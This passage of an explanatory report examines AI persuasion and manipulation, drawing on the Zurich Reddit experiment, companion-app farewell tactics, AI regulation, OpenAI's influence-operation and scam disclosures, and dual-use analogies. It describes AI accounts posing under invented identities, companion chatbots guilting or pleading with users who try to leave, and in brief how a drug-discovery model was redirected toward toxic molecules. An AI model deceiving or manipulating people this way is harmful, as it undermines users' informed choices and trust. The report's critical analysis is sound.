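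The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which members award to someone who has changed their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, a draft of the study put the AI's comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

Part of that advantage may have come from lies about who was speaking. One account posed as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and another as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A reader can't check such a story and may give it more weight than an argument. The deltas therefore don't show how much of the effect came from the model's skill at arguing and how much from invented experience.

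As a safeguard, human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. But the reviewers were part of the team whose experiment depended on the deception, and they let the false identities through. An outside reviewer might well have objected to the first false identity.

An ethics board at the university had approved the study. The forum's moderators say the researchers later changed the design without seeking further review, and contacted the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The researchers defended the work by citing the benefits of understanding AI persuasion. Sharwood reports that the university at first defended it too, saying that the insights were important, the risks were minimal, and stopping publication would be disproportionate.

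The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on people without their consent. Such a study can't show how people react when they think they are arguing with another member, so the Zurich team could claim that it needed deception to answer its question. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allow an exception to disclosure for ethical goals, which would have given that claim some support, but they also ban misinforming people, which would have ruled out inventing a hospital patient.

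Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers dropped the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

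The experiment caused process harm in El-Sayed's sense, because people weighed invented testimony as if it were real, though nobody has shown that it did lasting damage to any member of the forum. The researchers' public-interest aim did not prevent this deception and probably made it easier for them to justify. The study ended under pressure from the moderators and Reddit, who did not share that aim and could create problems for the researchers.

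### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Most makers of AI companions, which are chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners, earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges the model said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going. Others appealed to the fear of missing out (FOMO) by hinting at something the user would miss.

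The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit, and the app is meant to support mental health. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a designer's aims affect how an app behaves. The difference is too large to be chance. If Flourish manipulated people in even 1.5% of farewells, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no manipulation in 200 farewells. But Flourish is a single company, and it differed from the others in more than its purpose. Several of the other apps offer characters written by users, so a clingy farewell may sometimes have come from a customer who wanted a clingy character.

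Two experiments tested the tactics on people. In one, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They received one of six replies and could then leave or carry on. In the other, 1,137 adults read one of the same replies, except that the neutral goodbye was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
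|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleading that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply. The hint, which read "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked best and did not make people more eager to quit. Customers may punish a company whose chatbot begs or threatens, but they seem unlikely to punish one that uses the hint.

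Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger drove some of the replies to the cruder tactics, but enjoyment was not what kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in three quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite. These conversations suggest that a company can at least delay people who are trying to stop, although Fogg and a casino executive both said, in almost the same words, that you can't make people do something they don't want to do.

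Even the most effective tactic delayed participants by only about a minute and a half, and they were paid adults with no attachment to the companion. A lonely person who hears such a plea every night may lose far more time, but the experiments didn't test that.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know how the tactics got into the apps or whether the designers were aware of them. A company may have instructed its model to keep users talking. Or it may have trained the model on whatever kept people in the app, and the model may have learned the tactics without anyone asking for them. The commercial aim is the likely source of the harm in either case, but a rule that punished only deliberate manipulation might miss a company whose model learned the tactics in training.

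### Objective or effect in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban covers a system only if it seriously weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

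The word "effect" means a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it meant well. Under the Act's preamble, the provider or operator need not have intended the significant harm. Intent still matters somewhat, because the word "purposefully" describes the manipulative techniques themselves. A company whose model learned to plead with users during training could argue that nobody chose the technique on purpose. That argument would be harder to make if the company had seen the transcripts and left the model unchanged.

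De Freitas and colleagues think the farewell tactics are the kind of manipulation the Act prohibits. They may be right about the technique, but an extra 98 seconds of chat is hardly significant harm. A regulator would need evidence from people who had lost sleep, money or friendships to an app, and would have to link those losses to the manipulation.

The Act also divides responsibility using two other concepts. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This puts the purpose on public record, so nobody has to guess the founders' private hopes. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the dangers of both, which is much the same standard that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander set for designers.

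Systems intended to influence how people vote are on the Act's high-risk list. If a political party adapts a general-purpose chatbot to canvass voters, the party has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties for the resulting system. But a chatbot that sells loans or argues about vaccines would often fall outside the list, and its provider would then not have the high-risk duty to plan for foreseeable misuse.

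### The distributor's purpose in American copyright law

American courts have spent four decades on a similar problem, the liability of companies whose products help other people break copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers could use its Betamax video recorder to copy films and programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling a copying machine does not make the seller liable if the machine is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

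In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the defendants distributed file-sharing software that had both lawful and infringing uses. They lost because of evidence that they wanted people to use it for piracy. They had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music, and had made no effort to filter out infringing files. Their advertising income also grew with use. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. A company that distributed similar software without encouraging piracy could have avoided liability.

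The Court made intent still more important on 25 March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony Music*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing pirated music. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online to collect their subscription fees, while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion.

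The Court ruled for Cox on contributory liability, meaning responsibility for helping someone else infringe. This liability now requires intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), and a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a customer despite knowing about the infringement is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling overturns decades of lower-court decisions. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but argued for keeping other routes to liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

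These cases don't govern persuasion, but they show what happens when liability depends on purpose. Under a similar rule, someone who advertised a chatbot for cheating pensioners would be liable for frauds committed with it. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model would not be liable, even after thousands of complaints about the same customer, unless it had encouraged the fraud or tailored the model to it.

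There is a decent argument for that leniency. An internet provider that had to act on every accusation might disconnect a whole household because of one teenager, and a developer in the same position might drop any campaigner whose opponents complained. But the rule gives a company little legal reason to act on what it knows. The European approach gives it more, but requires proof of what a system did to people and how badly it hurt them.

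### Promises that outlast the people who made them

Good intentions last longer when developers give someone else the power to enforce them. A company that makes companion chatbots could promise users, in their contract, that the chatbot won't try to keep them talking after they first say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how an outsider can check such a promise, by saying goodbye 200 times and reading the replies. The test doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and a court or consumer agency could treat failure as a breach.

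Flourish's charter is a weaker promise than it may appear. In Delaware, where many American companies register, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose, but its users can't. A policy the company can rewrite by itself is weaker still, as OpenAI showed when it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025.

The health authority whose new director turned the vaccination chatbot against vaccines could have protected itself in a similar way. Its earlier, honest managers could have signed a contract that let the developer change the chatbot's goal only with the consent of an independent medical body. The director would have inherited that contract. He could still have closed the service or started another, but he could not have used the trusted one for this. In Zurich, the ethics board could have limited its approval to the exact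 design it had reviewed and given the forum's moderators a right to refuse. The study would then probably never have begun, because the moderators say they would have declined.

Contracts and approvals bind only the people who are party to them. Someone who learns persuasive methods from a book, or downloads an open-weight model and gives it a new goal, has made no such agreement. Only general laws such as Article 5 apply to that person, and a regulator can't enforce them until someone notices the manipulation and identifies who is behind it.

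## Whether misuse is caught after release and how much harm it does

A regulator usually has to wait for a complaint, but a developer that hosts its model has a record of what customers do with it. OpenAI searches its records for covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who they are. It has exposed 30 of them in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Experiments can't settle whether anyone catches the misuse that safeguards let through or how much harm it does, but OpenAI's reports on these cases give some evidence on both.

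### A research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two of the most successful operations. In one, Russian operators appear to have used an invented woman called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired real researchers in the region, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers wrote much of what the centre published.

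The operators also spread forgeries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied this. In Peru, the operators said they had posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that at least one such event took place. A Polish news story about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

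A filter on persuasive content would have caught little of this. The operators used ChatGPT for some fake documents and audio scripts, but mostly to write reports on their work for their superiors. These reports weren't addressed to voters, so a model that refuses to write propaganda would still write them. But OpenAI's investigators could also learn about the whole operation from the reports, including the parts that involved no AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI to do less work and that this "helped get them caught".

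The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors under seven invented bylines. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. These dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the invented journalists had been in print for about fifteen months when OpenAI exposed them. Linvill thinks that a few years ago such an operation would have found it much harder to write English that editors would accept.

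Closing the accounts did not remove the articles. NPR reported that the Middle East Monitor had run at least 21 of them and took down the invented authors' pages, but that one persona's posts were still up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos.

OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads. The Russian operation got a 5, the first that OpenAI has given, because a Polish politician had responded publicly. The Iranian articles got a 4, and the same operators' batches of social media comments got a 2. The scale does not measure how many people changed their minds, so the politician's response raised the score whether or not it affected any voters. OpenAI also warns against relying on the operators' own claims, because the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

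### A refusal that did not stop a campaign

Most of the operations OpenAI finds reach far fewer people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and had links to a network of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI rated the activity 1 and found that most of the posts got little or no response.

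The posts about electricity misled readers about who was speaking, but they linked to genuine news stories, so a truth constraint would probably have allowed most of them. OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it needs data centres and chose to present the campaign as an attack on American technological leadership. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it may affect which operations it publicises.

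OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a safeguard that worked as intended but made little difference. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help.

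The operators seem to have used a substitute, but OpenAI could not establish what it was. They may have switched to another model or written the plan themselves. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

Lack of public interest limited the campaign more than the refusal did. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. In another report, the user wrote that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

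### The operations missing from the record

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed, because nobody knows how many it missed. Those it caught may also have been unusually careless. The Russian operators described their work in detail to OpenAI, while a more disciplined group would have used an ordinary word processor. If careful operators also tend to be more effective, the published cases make influence operations look less effective than they are.

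A developer also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but not to write the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. If the operators had written their posts with another company's model, OpenAI would probably never have discovered the institute.

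Reports from other developers fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that Anthropic's account of an influence operation it exposed in 2025 allowed OpenAI to link the operation to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Either the group had moved to Claude after losing its ChatGPT accounts, or it had been using both. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that another Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed in October 2024, later tried to use ChatGPT again and also used other companies' tools to make videos. Investigators can trace such moves only between companies that look for misuse and publish what they find.

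Sometimes a recipient is the first to notice misuse. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes an email interview request whose loaded questions made its recipient suspicious. A better-written email might have gone unnoticed. The recipient forwarded the request to Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI safety nonprofit The Midas Project. Johnston found that the site behind it had published 94 articles through an automated system, which also used fake bylines to contact real people for quotes.

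### Why a detector would mostly flag honest users

A provider could try to find more misuse by running an automatic detector on every conversation. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations belongs to a manipulative campaign, and the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and they describe a good detector. A million conversations would then include 100 from campaigns and 999,900 others, and the detector would produce

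- 100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags, and
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones.

About 0.94% of flags would be correct (95 / (95 + 9,999)), because honest conversations are so much more common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 105 honest customers for each campaigner.

Catching the last 5% of campaign conversations would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 0.99%, so the provider would have to reduce false alarms instead. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 honest conversation in 10,500. That would be hard to achieve because honest fundraisers and campaigners also write emotional appeals.

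Staff could read the flagged conversations, but at five minutes each, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find 95 campaign conversations in a million. They would spend most of that time reading innocent people's private chats.

The provider could rule out most of the false flags if it had several independent kinds of evidence. Suppose it applies a second test with the same error rates to the flagged conversations, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. About 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. A third independent test would leave about 86 correct flags and one false one. Checking the same text again would not reduce false flags this much, because a charity's letter about starving children is likely to trigger the same false alarm each time.

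Investigators therefore examine accounts and the connections between them, as well as the text of conversations. OpenAI investigators Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang say they look for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination, and use AI agents to search for suspicious patterns on a larger scale. In one case, an account linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used a single prompt to write seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Any one tweet could have come from someone with strong opinions, but six apparently unrelated accounts posting text from the same batch was good evidence of a campaign.

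Investigators can also use a model's logs to connect activity that looks unrelated from outside. Nimmo told reporters that his team could not have linked a set of tweets to articles on Latin American websites without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). OpenAI also found a Russian operation in Africa through leads from Meta, and a group of fraudsters in Cambodia through leads from WhatsApp.

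This approach is much less effective when there is no hidden network to find. A company that instructs its sales agent to mislead customers uses one account in its own name, and its conversations look like ordinary business.

### Whether anyone is listening

Manipulation that nobody catches still does little harm if it doesn't reach people or change what they do. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies how AI affects society, makes the best case that this will limit the damage. He accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments and calls this the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

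Simon cites some of the strongest evidence for AI persuasion. In the large study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. A study in *Nature* found that chatbots changed people's preferences between candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections more than traditional video advertisements did. But Simon points out that the best evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. Outside an experiment, people have to choose to answer a stranger's message and keep talking.

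Suppose a campaign sends a million messages. If 1% of the recipients reply, 5% of those stay for a full conversation, and 10% of those do what the chatbot wants, the campaign gets

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 people.

A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 100, which is still very few for so many messages. The rates are invented, and a campaign with a good mailing list would do better, but most of the loss occurs before the chatbot presents any argument.

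The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful, but much smaller than the saving on writing, since a chatbot's text costs almost nothing to produce.

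OpenAI's cases support Simon's point about attention. The most popular of the six Rybar tweets had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. All six came from the same prompt, so audience size probably explains most of the difference in views. The ratings of whole operations follow a similar pattern.

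| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Impact rating (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked posts on US technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| Iranian social media comments | Batches of comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a website | 3 (low end) |
| Rybar network | Posts for accounts with large followings | 3 (top end) |
| Russian-linked articles in Africa | Articles placed on news sites | 4 (low end) |
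| Iranian invented journalists | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | 4 |
| Russian front research centre | Internal reports | 5 |

The operations with the widest reach found their audience through established news outlets. The African articles, for example, ran on real news sites, though mainly under the name of a supposed academic whom OpenAI could not trace. The Russian research centre scored highest, although its operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. OpenAI says its two October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

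People persuaded by a chatbot may not stay persuaded or pass the message on. In experiments, most of a chatbot's effect on political opinions faded within months, and people whom a chatbot had drawn towards a conspiracy theory were not much more inclined to post about it.

However, this evidence about reach comes mainly from posts and articles, which outsiders can find and count. They can't do the same for private conversations, where chatbots have been most persuasive. The evidence therefore supports Simon's case against propaganda on social media better than it supports any conclusion about one-on-one conversations with chatbots.

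### Audiences that already exist and victims who are few

Simon's argument applies less to the companies that own popular chatbots, because they already have people's attention. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems in early 2026. These people start the conversations themselves, often to get advice. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that the main problem is what the companies that own AI platforms prioritize and whom they run the platforms to benefit.

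With an audience of that size, a very small effect could decide a close contest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an electorate has a million voters and a fifth of them ask a chatbot about the election. If a slight bias in its answers moves 1 in 200 of those people from one candidate to the other, 1,000 voters switch and the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate. Some elections are that close, though most are not. Grok's owner has already shown how quickly a company can change the opinions its chatbot expresses.

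Monitoring would help little in that case, since the company responsible for the bias would also hold the logs. Users would be unlikely to notice the bias from their own conversations. Outsiders could look for it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions about both candidates, provided it gave them the same answers it gave voters.

An outside campaign would find it harder to use such small effects, because it rarely knows in advance which contest will be that close, and its opponents can buy the same chatbots. Price is probably not the main obstacle. By Chen's estimate, a campaign could persuade 2,000 voters with chatbots for $96,000 to $150,000, and many campaigns could already afford the $200,000 that traditional methods would cost.

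Fraud can succeed with a much smaller audience than an attempt to sway an election. The 50 people who did what the chatbot urged in the earlier example would decide very few elections. If each of them lost $3,000 to fraud, the fraudster would make $150,000.

One scam that OpenAI described in February shows how criminals get the attention they need. A group that very likely operated from Cambodia bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, a supposed mentor used ChatGPT to write messages pressing them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", ending with the largest payment, which the scammers called the "kill".

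OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Few of the victims had to be typical of the public, because the scammers could ignore everyone who saw through the advertisement and concentrate on the men who replied.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network, the one that WhatsApp helped to expose. It combined romance, investment and gambling scams with messages from fake police officers demanding fines. It may have contacted hundreds of people, and its messages mentioned individuals who had lost thousands of dollars, but the total loss is unknown. Some of the people writing the messages may have been trafficked, and the threat of a ban is unlikely to deter someone who is being forced to work.

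Nobody has a reliable figure for the total harm from fraud of this kind. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminals' use of AI for scams is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Developers can count the accounts they close, but they rarely learn what happened to the people those accounts targeted. Banks have some of this information, because victims of the dating scam paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. A bank that delayed a large first payment to a stranger could prevent the loss without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

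## What other dual-use technologies show

Banks can stop some frauds because the money has to pass through them. People have looked for similar points of control in other dual-use technologies, in some cases for decades. The results of those efforts help show what happens when people badly want to get around a safeguard, a question that experiments on chatbots leave open.

### Reversing a drug-discovery model

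Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses an AI model called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might treat diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how such software could be misused. MegaSyn normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. The team turned the penalty into a reward. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that MegaSyn then produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, including both known chemical weapons and new molecules.

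Only the penalty for toxicity kept the software harmless, and that penalty was part of the software's goal. People at the company had meant well for so long that they didn't look for the danger. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the team's 2022 paper, says, "The thought had never previously struck us." Ekins, who runs the company, and his co-authors called themselves naive.

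DebunkBot's purpose is as easy to reverse as the drug-discovery model's, and there is better evidence of what happens when it is reversed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested their reversed chatbot on real people, and it increased their belief in conspiracy theories. Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore treats the molecule demonstration as proof only that such a model is easy to redirect.

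The comparison fails after the design stage, because a molecule has to be made before it can hurt anyone, whereas a persuasive message needs only a reader once the model has written it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what looked possible in theory failed in practice. The team was less reassured, because many companies will synthesise molecules to order. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports the team's warning that this trade has few if any checks, though the companies could introduce them.

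The team proposed putting such models behind an interface on the developer's servers, limiting how many molecules each user could generate, and making new users wait while someone verified their credentials. But MegaSyn resembles open-source software that anyone can download, so an interface would restrict access only to the company's own version. Restrictions on a hosted chatbot likewise don't cover similar models that people can download.

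The team also withheld details of its method, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more of them. Such secrecy can slow down an imitator who lacks the expertise, but it would not help prevent misuse of DebunkBot, since anyone can work out how to tell a chatbot to argue for the other side.

The case also suggests that classifiers that detect manipulation, one of the safeguards proposed for persuasion systems, could be used to make a system more manipulative. To avoid toxic molecules, the company needed a model that could predict toxicity, and the same predictions then guided the search for poisons. Similarly, someone with a copy of a manipulation classifier could have a chatbot write a dozen replies and send the one rated most manipulative. They might not gain much, since manipulative tactics did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive in Google DeepMind's studies. Still, developers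 have some reason to keep their best classifiers on their own servers.

### A pill that was harder to crush

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid over twelve hours. People who abused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, began shipping only a new version that was much harder to crush. The price stayed the same and the switch covered the whole United States within days, which makes it an unusually good test of a safeguard built into a product.

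The safeguard worked by one measure. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) finds that self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths more than tripled over the same years, after a decade of little change.

Alpert and her co-authors tested whether the new pill was responsible by comparing states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin death rates in the two groups were nearly identical before 2010, then rose faster in the states with more misuse. Each percentage-point drop in misuse due to the new pill was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, that would explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the additional heroin deaths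 roughly offset the lives the new pill saved.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from monthly figures. Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, one month after the reformulation, and climbed fastest in states where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get.

The longer-term results look worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed states through 2017. In that year, the reformulation caused 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in states where earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation higher. They think the new pill expanded the illegal market by pushing users into it, and that dealers then began mixing in fentanyl, a far stronger opioid.

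Other economists dispute the link with heroin. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used a newly released record of every pain pill sold in the United States. From 2006 to 2012, OxyContin made up 3% of all pills containing oxycodone, its active ingredient, or about 20% by strength. The rest were mostly generics that people could still crush. In cities where OxyContin misuse had been high, extra sales of generics replaced 55% to 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Zhang and Guth reproduced the earlier result when they left generics out, but once they accounted for generics, they found no effect of the new pill on deaths from heroin or other opioids.

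Their evidence isn't conclusive either. People tended to misuse OxyContin and generics in the same places, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and in the main analysis neither had a statistically significant effect on heroin deaths. Alpert and colleagues had found that misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Zhang and Guth accept that some users may have moved to heroin. The 80% figure is probably best treated as an upper limit.

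Both sides of the dispute agree that many misusers switched to heroin or another company's pills, and neither found that the safeguard reduced total deaths. In *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) estimate that heroin deaths from 2009 to 2016 would have been up to 33% lower if users had been unable to switch to a third substitute, the prescription opioid Opana ER. This suggests that a safeguard does more good when the makers of all the close legal substitutes adopt it together. A rule that covered every hosted chatbot would likewise achieve more than one company's policy, though misusers could still switch to open-weight models.

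A safeguard can block the method of misuse it targets without reducing the overall harm. In 2020 an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed ten years of evidence on an opioid pill redesigned to resist tampering. The panel voted 20 to 7 that the new pill had reduced snorting and injecting (The Hospitalist, 2020). Only two members thought it had reduced abuse overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. Users could still swallow several pills at once. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* reports that most opioid-related deaths in Canada did not involve pill tampering. A ban on manipulative tactics could fail in the same way, because a political chatbot can be about as persuasive without them.

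One doctor on the panel worried that a pill labelled "abuse-deterrent" would give prescribers a false sense of security. An operator who buys a chatbot certified as truthful might similarly stop checking what it leaves out.

Some differences between opioids and AI persuasion favor safeguards, but not all do. Addiction gives people a powerful reason to find a substitute. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs altogether. A sales manager whose chatbot refuses to lie doesn't have an addiction driving him to replace it. Heroin is also more dangerous than the pill it replaced, whereas a substitute chatbot is usually no more persuasive than the original, so switching alone shouldn't leave targets worse off than if there had been no safeguard. However, the danger to themselves must deter some people from turning to heroin,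 while a fraudster who switches models passes the whole risk on to his victims.

### Customers who passed the checks and copies that escaped

Cobalt Strike is a program that lets security testers imitate an intruder who has already broken into a company's network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have used stolen copies with the licence check removed. They used these copies to spread types of ransomware that Microsoft linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

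The owner could still act against illegal copies. In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group obtained an American court order, based partly on copyright, that let them cut off servers running such copies. In June 2024 the British National Crime Agency led an international operation that gave internet companies a list of 690 addresses connected with criminal use. The companies took down 593 of them within a week. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

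That is a better result than almost anything recorded for persuasion systems, but Fortra counted copies of its own product, not break-ins. Microsoft had warned in 2022 that attackers were adopting Sliver, an open-source alternative that anyone can legally copy. Attacks may therefore have fallen by much less than 80%.

Even this success would be hard to repeat with persuasion systems. A server running Cobalt Strike responds to other computers in recognisable ways, so investigators can scan the internet for it. But someone can run a language model on a disconnected laptop and paste its messages into an ordinary email. A developer that publishes an open-weight model has also given people permission to copy it, which weakens any copyright claim.

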